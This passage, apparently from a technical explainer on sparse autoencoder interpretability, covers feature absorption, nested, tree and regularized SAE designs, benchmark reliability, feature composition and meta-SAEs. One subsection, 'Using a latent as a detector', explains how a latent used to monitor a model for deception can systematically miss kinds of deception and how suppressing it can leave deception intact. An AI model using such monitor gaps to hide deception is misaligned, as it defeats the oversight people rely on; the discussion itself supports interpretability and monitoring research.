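The gap comes from the encoder. The parent's latent keeps the correct decoder direction, u, but its encoder direction becomes u − v. The dot product of u − v with u is 1, and with u + v it is 0, so the latent turns off when the child is present. An analyst who inspected only the decoder would find a perfect match for the parent feature.

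### Partial absorption

Real features probably vary in strength, and the toy model behaves differently when they do. Chanin and colleagues varied the parent feature's strength around 1 and kept the child's fixed. When both features had strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.90, its latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire.

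These numbers fit a child latent that always adds 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent's latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 in the first case, 0.12 in the second, and nothing at 0.75. A single latent can't adjust the ratio between two features, so the SAE needs the parent's latent for small corrections.

Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another run, the child feature appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone.

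Replacing the L1 penalty does not remove the incentive for absorption. A BatchTopK SAE does not penalize large activations, but it limits how many latents can be active. Absorption frees one latent, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on a slightly larger toy model with 12 features and found the same gap.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

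Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Google DeepMind has released a large collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope for this model. The researchers chose a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to name.

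For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activation vector along a single direction. They trained it on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. In an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 was the clear match for S. Its F1 score was 0.81. F1 combines *precision*, the share of detections that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true cases detected.

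Latent 6510 fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

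To see whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ran an *ablation*, setting one latent at a time to zero and measuring the effect on the model's answer. Their measure was the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the model's output. Removing latent 1085 lowered the measure by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

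Latent 1085 presumably also carries information about the meaning of "short", which could have caused the drop. The researchers therefore removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect on the first letter. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.12, so the removed part accounts for only about 1.4% of the latent direction's squared length.

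### Why the gap lies in the dictionary

Perhaps latent 6510 doesn't activate on "short" because the model stores the word's spelling in some special way and doesn't represent it as starting with S. In that case, the latent would accurately reflect the model's behaviour.

The probe's result is evidence against this. The probe takes the original activation vector as input, without any SAE, and correctly classifies "short" using the same direction as for other words that start with S. The model's activations therefore contain that direction even when latent 6510 is inactive.

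A probe can also detect information that a model never uses, so the ablation tests whether the model uses the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 removes the S direction from the activation vector, and the model's preference for the letter S drops sharply. When the ablation leaves the S direction in place, the preference remains. The model therefore relies on that direction for "short", and the dictionary merely assigns it to a different latent.

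These experiments do not prove that "starts with S" is a single unit in the network, because the researchers chose the concept and trained the probe to find it. But the conclusion about latent 6510 doesn't depend on how the network divides up its features. The latent does not activate on "short", and it would be wrong to infer from this that first-letter information is absent.

### Measuring how often absorption happens

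Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into an *absorption rate* that a program can compute for any letter and SAE.

1. Find the latents for the letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
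3. Estimate the effect of ablating every other latent on each of these words. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that other reasonable values work about as well. For the lead over the runner-up, any value between 0.5 and 3.0 should work.

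The metric is deliberately strict and probably undercounts absorption. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, and partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will give its answer, so an ablation at the word no longer affects the answer. Absorption may well continue in the later layers.

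Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, as the toy model suggests. A wider dictionary has more room for latents like the one for "short", and a stricter limit on active latents increases the benefit of switching off the general latent. The rate showed no clear trend across layers but varied widely between letters.

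First-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 had high precision but missed many words. With a high L0, the latents caught more words but also fired on many that started with other letters, so a higher L0 does not simply fix the problem.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, extended the metric to all layers. Its version also counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once, because manual inspection had found cases that the original metric missed. Rates from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

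### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder directions to differ, so an obvious fix is to tie them together. If the parent's latent uses u for both, its dot product with the activation vector is 1 whether the input is u or u + v, so no threshold can turn the latent off for one input and leave it on for the other. In toy models, SAEs with tied weights recover the parent and the child separately.

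Tying the weights makes latents less precise when features overlap. Suppose two unrelated features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3. A tied latent for the first receives an input of 0.3 whenever the second appears alone at strength 1. An untied encoder can turn slightly away from the second direction and cancel this interference. The same freedom produces the gap in the toy model, so tying the weights prevents this useful correction as well as the gap. Tying works best when feature directions are nearly perpendicular, but superposition means that some of them overlap. Success with a handful of artificial features also doesn't establish that tied SAEs work well on a large language model.

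Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch could instead be a warning sign of absorption in an ordinary SAE. If a latent's encoder direction tilts away from the direction of a more specific latent, absorption may be the cause, although there could be other causes.

### Requiring the general latents to work alone

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, left the encoder free and changed the loss. Their *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Each larger one includes all the latents of the smaller ones, and each must reconstruct the input on its own. Without the terms for sparsity and inactive latents, the loss is

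$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert h - \hat{h}_{m} \rVert_2^2,$$

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only.

In the parent and child example, the smallest dictionary might hold only the parent's latent. If that latent fires on u + v, which makes up 5% of inputs, the small dictionary misses only v, an error of 1, but if absorption stops the latent from firing, it misses all of u + v, an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average reconstruction error and reduces the average L1 penalty by only 0.03 before weighting by λ. It now lowers the total loss only if the sparsity weight λ is above about 1.7.

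Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a tree of features, where a standard SAE showed absorption and the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. They then used a small transformer trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a latent for female names that fired on both.

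Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents, with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 nested inside. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It also needed only one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

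This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, but the method has its own bias. It assumes that general features belong in the small dictionaries and specific ones in the rest, and the researcher chooses the boundaries. If a parent and its child are both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction includes both, and the nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption between them.

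The small dictionaries can also distort the latents they contain. In the toy model, the parent's latent can reduce the small dictionary's error by tilting towards v, because it then also captures part of the child. With the two reconstructions weighted equally and no sparsity penalty, the best direction for this latent is about 7 degrees from u. This is a mild case of feature hedging, in which a dictionary mixes correlated features because it is too narrow to separate them.

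Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that even with nesting, latents can be redundant and are not guaranteed to reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### Giving each latent a parent

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which general latent a specific one belongs to. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build these relations into the dictionary. They arrange the latents in layers and assign each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent at all. If fᵢ is the activation that latent i would otherwise have, its final activation is

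$$f_i^* = f_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{parent}(i)}^* > 0\big].$$

A child latent can fire only when its parent does. This prevents full absorption between an assigned pair, because the child cannot fire in the parent's place. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to other parents. It also uses a nested loss, similar to the Matryoshka loss, so that parents have to contribute to the reconstruction.

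On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. They also had many more dead latents (ones that never fire), which Cao and colleagues attribute to their rigid structure.

The rule prevents gaps but doesn't ensure that a parent and child are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was active whenever a latent for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", was active. The time latent fired only weakly on the political words, which had nothing to do with its apparent meaning. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, so many specific latents looked like its children.

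Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the decoder directions of both parent and child align with the child's concept, as measured by a linear probe. Tree SAEs contained more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did, but some of their assigned pairs still failed. A false parent creates the opposite problem to absorption, firing when its own concept is absent. Its child can fire only when the parent is active, so a detector for time expressions might respond to a sentence about Republicans.

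The tree also allows each latent only one immediate parent. The word "short" starts with S, is an adjective and describes size, and none of these categories contains the others. If the tree places "short" under adjectives, its latent can still absorb the direction for words that start with S. Tree SAEs therefore replace the flat dictionary's bias with a strong assumption about how concepts are organized.

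### Penalizing latents that point the same way

Absorption makes a child's decoder direction more similar to its parent's, and this suggests a repair that needs no hierarchy. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, short for cross-sample consistency regularization, add a penalty on similar latents. For each latent i they find the latent j with the most similar decoder direction. The penalty is the average over all latents of

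$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j\rVert_2\big),$$

where ρᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity, set to zero if negative, and Zᵢ lists latent i's activations across a batch of inputs.

In the toy model, when the parent and child have separate latents, the parent's fires 25 times in a batch of 100 inputs and the child's fires 5 times. The two lengths are √25 and √5, which add up to 7.24. With full absorption they are √20 and √10, which add up to 7.63. Absorption therefore increases the sum of these lengths, although it reduces the L1 penalty.

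That factor alone would not eliminate absorption, because the sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the child's latent has absorbed one third of the parent's direction. Jin and colleagues prove that their sum of lengths discourages absorption only above such a threshold. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs were above it. In the toy model, the similarity factor discourages the remaining absorption, since it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular and 0.5 under full absorption.

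Jin and colleagues compared C²R with other designs, all with 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 100. One, OrtSAE, penalizes similar decoder directions without using activations. The last column measures how well the model's output survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, where 1 is perfect.

| SAE | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Output score, Gemma 2 2B |
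|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.960 |

According to the paper's text, C²R has the lowest absorption in these comparisons, but in the paper's tables Matryoshka SAEs have the lowest on both models. On a third model, Qwen3 8B, C²R had the lowest rate, though even BatchTopK's was below 0.01. C²R's clearer advantage over Matryoshka SAEs is that it preserves the model's output slightly better. C²R's lead over OrtSAE on Gemma is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals from five training runs overlap.

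A stronger penalty reduces absorption further but also lowers the output score. When Jin and colleagues doubled the penalty's weight, absorption on Gemma fell from 0.059 to 0.043 and the output score fell from 0.963 to 0.952.

C²R assumes that similar directions indicate redundancy, though it does not assume a tree. If a network gives related features similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the penalty could push their latents apart or suppress one of them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for distinct features whose directions partly align.

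### Whether less absorption means a better dictionary

A low absorption rate is not enough to show that a dictionary matches the network. Jin and colleagues tried a version of C²R that penalized all pairs of latents instead of only the most similar ones. Absorption fell to 0.026, less than half the rate of the full method. But the output score dropped to 0.944, and the latents were much more similar to one another than those in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

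Some of the other tests used to support these repairs are unreliable. Bussmann et al. and Jin et al. both cite two SAEBench scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Each score measures whether deleting the latents associated with a concept removes that concept and leaves others intact. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that with 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as SAEs received more training. If taken at face value, this would mean that training makes SAEs worse. With 50 latents deleted, changing only the evaluation's random seed made the targeted probe perturbation score vary by 23% of its average. Chanin recommends against using either score. The audit did not cover the absorption metric, which is meant to diagnose one specific failure.

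Synthetic data allow a more direct check because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared five SAE designs on data with 16,384 features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, even though their reconstructions were poor. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many of their latents were dead.

This supports the idea that a less accurate reconstruction can come with better latents. But a design that favours a hierarchy should do well on these data, because about two thirds of the features, as Chanin describes them, belong to trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is. How well the result carries over to a language model depends on how much of the model's structure is hierarchical, which is part of what researchers hope to learn from SAEs.

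The evidence on absorption in language models is also narrow, since the standard metric only covers first letters, which are easy to check. Nobody has a comparable set of correct labels for concepts such as deception, so a fix that works for spelling may work less well for them.

### Using a latent as a detector

A company might monitor a language model with a latent that seems to represent deception. The examples that activate it most strongly all involve deception, so the label looks right. But checking those examples tests only the latent's precision. They don't include the failures absorption causes, where the latent should have fired and didn't.

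The missed cases are systematic. Latent 6510 misses "short" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word, so testing the same word in more sentences would not average out the error. A deception latent could likewise miss a common kind of deception, such as a well-known type of scam, because the dictionary has a separate latent for it. A general latent's firing can be good evidence that the concept is present, but its failure to fire is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent.

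The same caution applies to interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B reported by setting the latent for the correct letter to zero and activating the latent for another. This often worked in the best SAEs, but the effect varied widely around the average, with some words changing completely and others not at all. Switching off latent 6510 can't remove the S direction from "short", since latent 1085 supplies it. Trying to suppress deception this way could leave part of it untouched.

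A user can look for gaps by collecting labelled examples, including unusual ones, and measuring how many the latent misses. When it misses one, checking the other active latents may reveal which of them absorbed the concept. Adding up every active latent's contribution to the concept's direction is safer than relying on one latent, because the sum includes contributions like that of latent 1085. But finding that direction requires training a linear probe, which the user could then apply directly to the model's activations. On the first-letter task, no Gemma Scope SAE had latents that matched the probes' average F1 score.

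## Latents that combine several concepts

Absorption depends on one feature implying another, as "labrador" implies "dog". The sparsity penalty can also favour a single latent for two unrelated concepts, such as "blue" and "square", which is called *feature composition*. The example of coloured shapes comes from Thorpe (1989), who used it to compare ways neurons could encode objects. Olah (2023) borrowed it in *Distributed Representations*, and Leask and colleagues apply it to SAEs.

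### Six latents or nine

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular unit vectors. The activation vector for a blue square is b + s, the sum of the vectors for blue and square. An SAE with one latent for each colour and each shape reconstructs this vector with two activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. As with "the in physics", a single latent for the combination lowers the penalty to √2, or about 1.41.

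The combined solution needs a larger dictionary, because the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values and not their sum. The gap widens with every property added:

| Properties, with three values each | Separate latents | L1 cost | Combined latents | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1.41 |
| Colour, shape and size | 9 | 3 | 27 | 1.73 |
| Colour, shape, size and texture | 12 | 4 | 81 | 2 |

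Six combined latents would leave three of the nine coloured shapes without a latent, and the other latents can't reconstruct them. A latent for blue circles could supply the blue of a blue square, but it would also add some circle, and latents can't take negative values to subtract it. A dictionary with seven latents has room for the six separate ones and one combination, so composition can begin with just one extra latent.

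A combined latent saves 0.59 for every object even if colour and shape are independent. When all nine combinations are equally common, an object's colour gives no information about its shape, but every object still has one colour and one shape.

The saving depends on how many features appear at once. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the researchers describe two groups of nine features, with three from each group active at a time. Eighteen separate latents give an L0 of 6. With 81 combined latents, one for each cross-group pair, the latents for all nine pairs of active features would fire, giving an L0 of 9. In principle, three of those latents could cover all six features, but an SAE's encoder computes each latent's activation separately and has no obvious way to select three and suppress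 the others.

A latent for blue squares is an artifact only if the network itself keeps colour and shape apart, and it may not. Olah points out that if a network has one neuron per combination, a neuron in the next layer can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. A single neuron can't do this if colour and shape are separate, because it adds a score for the colour to a score for the shape. The scores of the two wanted objects then sum to the same total as the scores of the two unwanted ones, so the wanted objects can't both be above a threshold while the unwanted ones are both below it.

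A linear probe wouldn't show which kind of network this is, because a probe for "red" would succeed even on the network with one neuron per combination, by adding up all the neurons for red objects. Olah thinks such a network still shouldn't count as having a "red" feature.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss ways networks might bind concepts together, some of which would turn m features into as many as m² combined ones. They suggest this could be why Bricken and colleagues found one latent for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions. But the sparsity penalty would produce the same latents even if the network represented prepositions and contexts as separate features.

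### Common pairs and rare features

Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that combined latents can also push other features out of the dictionary. For example, suppose two features are common and often appear together, and a third is rare. An SAE with three latents could represent each feature once, or it could use one latent for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the pair, leaving none for the third.

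An SAE's encoder can easily make these distinctions. If x and y are 1 when the first and second features are present and 0 otherwise, the three latents can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1),$$

and exactly one of them fires whenever either feature is present.

With a sparsity weight λ of 0.1, the combined latent lowers the training loss by about 0.059 each time the pair occurs. Leaving the third feature out of the dictionary adds 1 to the squared error and removes 0.1 from the penalty each time that feature occurs, which raises the loss by 0.9. So the dictionary without the third feature has the lower loss if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as that feature. Word and topic frequencies in ordinary text differ by far more than that.

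Neither a smaller λ nor a wider dictionary reliably solves the problem. A smaller λ weakens the incentive, but it also makes the codes less sparse and so harder to interpret. A wider dictionary has room for the third feature, but the SAE may use that room for more combinations. If the first two features vary in strength, a single latent can't match every ratio between them, so the SAE can lower its loss with extra latents for "mostly the first" and "mostly the second".

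Till explained feature splitting in the same way, since a larger dictionary has room for more specific combinations. Till proposed penalizing latents with similar decoder directions. This would also test whether the network's features are close to perpendicular, because they probably are not if the penalty makes reconstruction much worse. One reader tried a version of the penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0, but the reader did not report whether the combined latents had disappeared.

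### An experiment with known features

Leask and colleagues also cite a toy experiment from March 2024 in which researchers looked for composition where the right answer was known. The researchers trained a tiny network to compress four numbers, which can be thought of as red, blue, square and circle, into two and then recover the original four. Every example had one colour and one shape, and all four pairs were equally likely. The network put red and blue at opposite ends of one axis and square and circle at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the two compressed numbers, trying five learning rates and five sparsity weights.

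With only two colours and two shapes, the combined solution is no larger than the separate one, because both need four latents (2 + 2 = 2 × 2).

In the first version, the colour and the shape in each example had equal strength. At one typical setting, only one of five SAEs found any of the original features, and most of the latents pointed between the axes. In the second version, the two strengths were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The SAEs found the combined directions more cleanly in this version at almost every setting, although the researchers had expected the change to make composition harder.

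The L1 penalty explains why the combined directions still win. If the colour has strength a and the shape strength b, latents along the axes cost a + b. Latents along the diagonals need activations of (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, which add up to

$$\sqrt2\,\max(a,b).$$

When the two concepts have independent random strengths, the average L1 penalty is 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the axes. Both use two active latents, so the preference for the diagonals comes from the L1 penalty rather than from a smaller number of active latents. When the strengths are equal, the difference is much larger, with 0.71 for the diagonals and 1 for the axes.

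The researchers also tried Till's remedy, a penalty on similar directions, and found that it did not help. The four diagonal directions are perpendicular or opposite to one another, like the four original ones, so the penalty is the same for both dictionaries and could not have helped.

### Whether the data contain the original features

One reader objected that the SAEs had not failed. An SAE receives only points in a plane, and infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes describe a plane equally well. Someone else could have generated the same points from different features, so no change to the SAE's loss could recover the ones the researchers had in mind.

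*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) puts the general problem in one line. If activations y come from hidden variables z through a dictionary A, then for any invertible matrix M,

$$y=Az=(AM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so a different dictionary with different variables produces exactly the same data.

The objection is correct for the first version of the experiment, in which the strengths were equal. Every point in that dataset lies on one of two diagonals, so the diagonals are the natural description of the data. The researchers agreed that the dataset's true features were not the ones they had claimed.

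It goes too far for the second version, where the points fill a square evenly and the position along one original axis is independent of the position along the other. Positions along the diagonals are not independent, because a point near the end of one diagonal must be close to the middle of the other. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method that looks for directions whose values are independent, could therefore recover the original axes from these points, even though the L1 penalty favours the diagonals.

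In a third version, 75% of examples had only a colour or only a shape, so most points lay exactly on the original axes. More of the lowest-loss SAEs found the original features, but not reliably, and no learning rate or sparsity weight worked consistently.

Some of these failures may have come from the training process. Another reader noticed that many of the SAEs in the first version had not reached the lowest possible loss, which perfectly diagonal latents would have given. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a more extreme case using artificial features with the kind of nesting that leads to absorption. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered the full dictionary or merged features. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the latents typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature, and about ten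 times too many were active. Calculating which dictionary has the lowest loss shows what training favors, but trained SAEs may not learn that dictionary.

### Taking a latent apart

Nobody knows the original features in a language model, so Leask and colleagues looked for signs in the SAE that its latents combine simpler ones. They trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. If "blue square" is blue plus square and "blue circle" is blue plus circle, a small dictionary should be able to rebuild both from shared parts.

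The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

The latent for Albert Einstein, one of the clearest cases, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, references to Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

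The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to test whether such descriptions made sense in general. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, the model received the descriptions of the active meta-latents and had to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

This test is fairly easy. The four wrong candidates were random, so "sports" would often be enough to pick out rugby. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description from the latents that activated it, which would normally include the latent GPT-4o-mini later had to identify. The score is good evidence that the meta-latents are related to the latent, but not that the latent is made up of them.

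### Whether the parts are more basic

The 55% figure does show that the decoder directions share a lot of structure. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction. Fitting the dictionary to the data would raise that percentage somewhat, but hardly to 55%.

However, this shared structure could have two sources. The SAE may combine features that the network represents separately into a single "Einstein" latent. Or the network may have its own Einstein feature, placed close to those for scientists and Germans because they lead to similar predictions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured for related features generally. The decoder direction would look much the same in both cases, and decoder directions are a meta-SAE's only input.

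The parts also don't fully identify Einstein, since most of them fit Max Planck too. On average, 45% of the variance in a direction remains unexplained, and some of that variance may distinguish one famous German scientist from another.

Like any other sparse dictionary, a meta-SAE is biased toward combining concepts that often occur together. If "famous scientist" is a common combination among the decoder directions, a single meta-latent for the pair saves an active unit, just as a latent for blue squares does. One could train another SAE on the meta-latents to split them further. The meta-latents are broader than the original latents mainly because there are only 2,304 of them, too few to include one for every famous person.

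Leask and colleagues found that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. They take this as evidence that large dictionaries combine the latents of small ones, but it fits equally well with the idea that small dictionaries merge the latents of large ones. In an early write-up, they said they would not be surprised if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size.

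A comparison of two kinds of SAE gives better evidence that the SAE's training contributes to the shared structure. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, giving each meta-SAE a quarter as many latents as the SAE it decomposed. For the largest dictionaries, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions but only 42% in the Matryoshka ones. Both SAEs had learned from the same network's activations, so the difference can't come from the network. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 42% comes from the network.

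In an informal test, the meta-SAE researchers edited GPT-2 small's latent for Tokyo by removing some of its meta-latents and adding some from Paris. One edit changed the model's preferred language for Tokyo to French and its currency to the euro, while the country and continent stayed Japan and Asia. This suggests that the model's later layers respond to some of the parts separately. But the researchers searched through all the combinations to find edits that worked, many edits were impossible, and one that moved Tokyo to France relied on a meta-latent for words that end in "-us".

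*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) turned the diagnosis into a training method. The meta-SAE and the main SAE train in alternation, and the main SAE's loss penalizes each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. The latents also became slightly easier to describe, with a score for how well a written description predicts a latent's behaviour rising from 0.230 to 0.248 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Reconstruction became slightly worse.

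But Levinson's examples show a different kind of change. One latent for the word "too" split into two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The original latent fired on either meaning, whereas a "blue square" latent fires only when both concepts are present. Levinson also grants that Einstein may be a good use of a latent, and found that a stronger penalty made the correlations worse. The method treats a direction that is easy to rebuild from others as a fault, so it would also break up an Einstein feature that the network really has.

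### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that the difficulty goes beyond SAEs. It distinguishes *features of the activations*, which describe patterns in the activation vectors, from *features of the model*, which the model's own computations use. Any method that studies the activations of one layer in isolation finds features of the activations, which are not guaranteed to match the features of the model.

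Activations can contain patterns that the model does not use. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, because of some fact about the world, but treats them as unrelated. The curve still appears in the activations, and an analyst might easily mistake it for something the model had learned.

Computation also leaves by-products. The post describes a layer of ten neurons, each computing a function of the form ReLU(ax + b). The next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs, which approximates x². That sum corresponds to one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. An SAE trained on the ten activations would find several directions, but probably not that one, because only the next layer's weights distinguish it from the others. In a large model with thousands of overlapping computations, the by-products of each would still fire on related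 inputs and could look meaningful.

Another of the post's examples has two colours and two shapes. Latents that each represent a combination of colour and shape describe the model correctly if later layers use those combinations, but not if later layers read colour and shape independently, however well the latents reconstruct the activations. Choosing the sparsest dictionary doesn't resolve this, because the model may not compute with the sparsest description of its activations.

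One of several objections readers raised in the post's discussion was that researchers can test a latent after finding it, by changing it and observing the model's output. This helps with the ignored curve, since changing an ignored pattern should have no effect, but it is less useful for composition. Deleting a "blue square" latent removes both blue and square from the activation vector, so the output will change whether the model uses the pair or the two parts separately. A more informative experiment would remove only the blue and check whether the model still treats the object as a square.

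Using a "red square" latent instead of separate "red" and "square" latents can hide a simple rule from an analyst. Another reader considered the choice moot, because a model doesn't use human concepts anyway and an analyst only needs a usable translation. The total influence of "red" on a later layer is the same whether one latent carries it or it is spread over "red square" and "red circle". But if the layer simply reads the direction for red, an analyst with combined latents will see a separate connection for every kind of red object, and with hundreds of contexts will no longer be able to see that one rule explains them all.

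The researchers answered that the same defence would justify studying individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations without any reconstruction error, and every feature of the model is some combination of them, yet they are hard to interpret. The reader replied that "red square" is at least a concept a person can understand, which is an advantage over most neurons.

The researchers accepted that their argument isn't conclusive, and noted that they had written "may be" in the title. They recommend methods that use more information about the computation. Some already exist, such as *transcoders*, which predict a layer's output from its input, and *crosscoders*, which learn one dictionary for several layers. The researchers agreed with a reader that the basic forms of these methods don't solve the problem of the coloured shapes, because if every layer contains the same colours and shapes,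 a combined latent is sparser in all of them. For the x² example, a reader showed that the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations points exactly along the direction that matters, so a method could use the gradient to find it.

There may also be no single correct dictionary. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a hypothetical model that represents a thousand animals as mixtures of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, in a space with one dimension for each attribute. Some of the model's circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction, perhaps to predict an allergic reaction. A dictionary of animals makes the first kind of circuit simple to describe and the second very complicated, while a dictionary of attributes does the reverse.

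Including all 1,050 directions in the dictionary doesn't help. The animal directions alone reconstruct the whole activation vector, and so do the attribute directions, so a dictionary with both has to halve every activation. A circuit that reads "elephant" would then appear to get half its input from the elephant latent and half from the fifty attribute latents.

One reader replied that this was the coloured-shapes problem again, with the attributes as the basic units and the animals as merely combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that some combinations are still special because the model has circuits for them, and that an analyst who listed only the attributes would struggle to notice this. On this view, "Einstein" can be both a combination and a feature, since one circuit might read "German" from the activation vector while another retrieves the date of Einstein's Nobel Prize. Bushnaq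 suggests starting from the weights, separating them into simple circuits, and seeing which directions each circuit reads and writes.

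## Features that change with sparsity, dictionary size and random seed

The latents an SAE learns depend on its dictionary size, L0 and random seed, even when the model it is trained on stays the same.

### When too few latents can fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with a different L0 learns the wrong latents. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for several SAE designs and prefer the design with the lowest error at each L0.

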